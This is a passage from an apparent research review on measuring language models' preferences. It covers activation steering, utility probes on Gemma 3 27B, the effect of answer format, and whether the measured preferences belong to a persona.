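They then took the average activity for pleasure prompts, subtracted the average for pain prompts, and scaled the difference to a unit vector *v*. Adding a multiple of it to the activity *h* at some point in the network,

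$$h \leftarrow h + \varepsilon v$$

changed the difference between the logits for 2 and 3. The largest effects came from the attention output of layer 14, and many attention heads contributed. So the vector does influence the choice, but it may not represent pain and pleasure alone. The prompts tied pain to the digit 3 and pleasure to the digit 2, so *v* could partly encode which digit the prompt singled out.

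Work on task preferences avoids that problem by training the probe on one task at a time, with no options or labels in the prompt. Researchers fitted utilities to Gemma 3 27B's choices among 10,000 tasks and trained a probe to predict those utilities. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the utilities on new tasks and 0.82 on topics it had never seen. For pairs of tasks where the model had been undecided, adding the probe's direction to the model's activity at one task's words and subtracting it at the other's changed the probability of choosing the first task by about 17 percentage points. Random directions had almost no effect.

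A probe could score well by recognising mathematics problems, which Gemma tends to prefer, without representing preference itself. The good results on unseen topics are evidence against this. So is a further test in which a system prompt gave the model new preferences, such as a dislike of cheese, and the probe's output for the relevant tasks changed along with the model's choices. However, text features from an unrelated embedding model predicted the utilities almost as well as a probe on Gemma's base version did, so much of the information such probes use may just describe the task.

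### Values, format or persona

The internal evidence makes it unlikely that preferences are only a product of the A-or-B format. A probe trained on prompts that contain no choice still predicts the model's choices. In the study by Slama and colleagues, pairwise answers, written rankings and donation advice largely agreed.

The format has more influence on how strong a preference looks and on close comparisons. When GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose among twelve tasks, their ratings relative to doing nothing kept the same sign in free text and in a forced format, but some differed considerably in size. Option order can decide the ranking in questions like Wasson and colleagues' moral trade-offs, which paired violations of similar severity. *Utility Engineering* and the donation study included many options far apart from each other, which helps explain their tidier results.

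Preferences that are stable and visible inside the network can still belong to a persona rather than to the model in general. When researchers told Gemma 3 27B to play a sadist, harmful requests became its favourite kind of task, and the probe trained on its default choices no longer predicted its preferences (a correlation of −0.16). For a milder character, an aesthete, the correlation was 0.73. Researchers who measure a ranking on the default Assistant would therefore need to measure it again when the model plays another character.

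The ranking still matters because the Assistant is the character most users meet. Researchers could test how much the ranking depends on the persona by measuring the same pairs under several personas, using both option orders, two sets of labels and two answer formats for each. None of these studies has done this in full. If changing the persona reorders the options much more than changing the format does, the rankings belong to the characters, but if changing the format reorders them just as much, the measurement is at fault. Adding a task such as donation advice for each persona would show whether the advice follows that persona's own ranking or the Assistant's.
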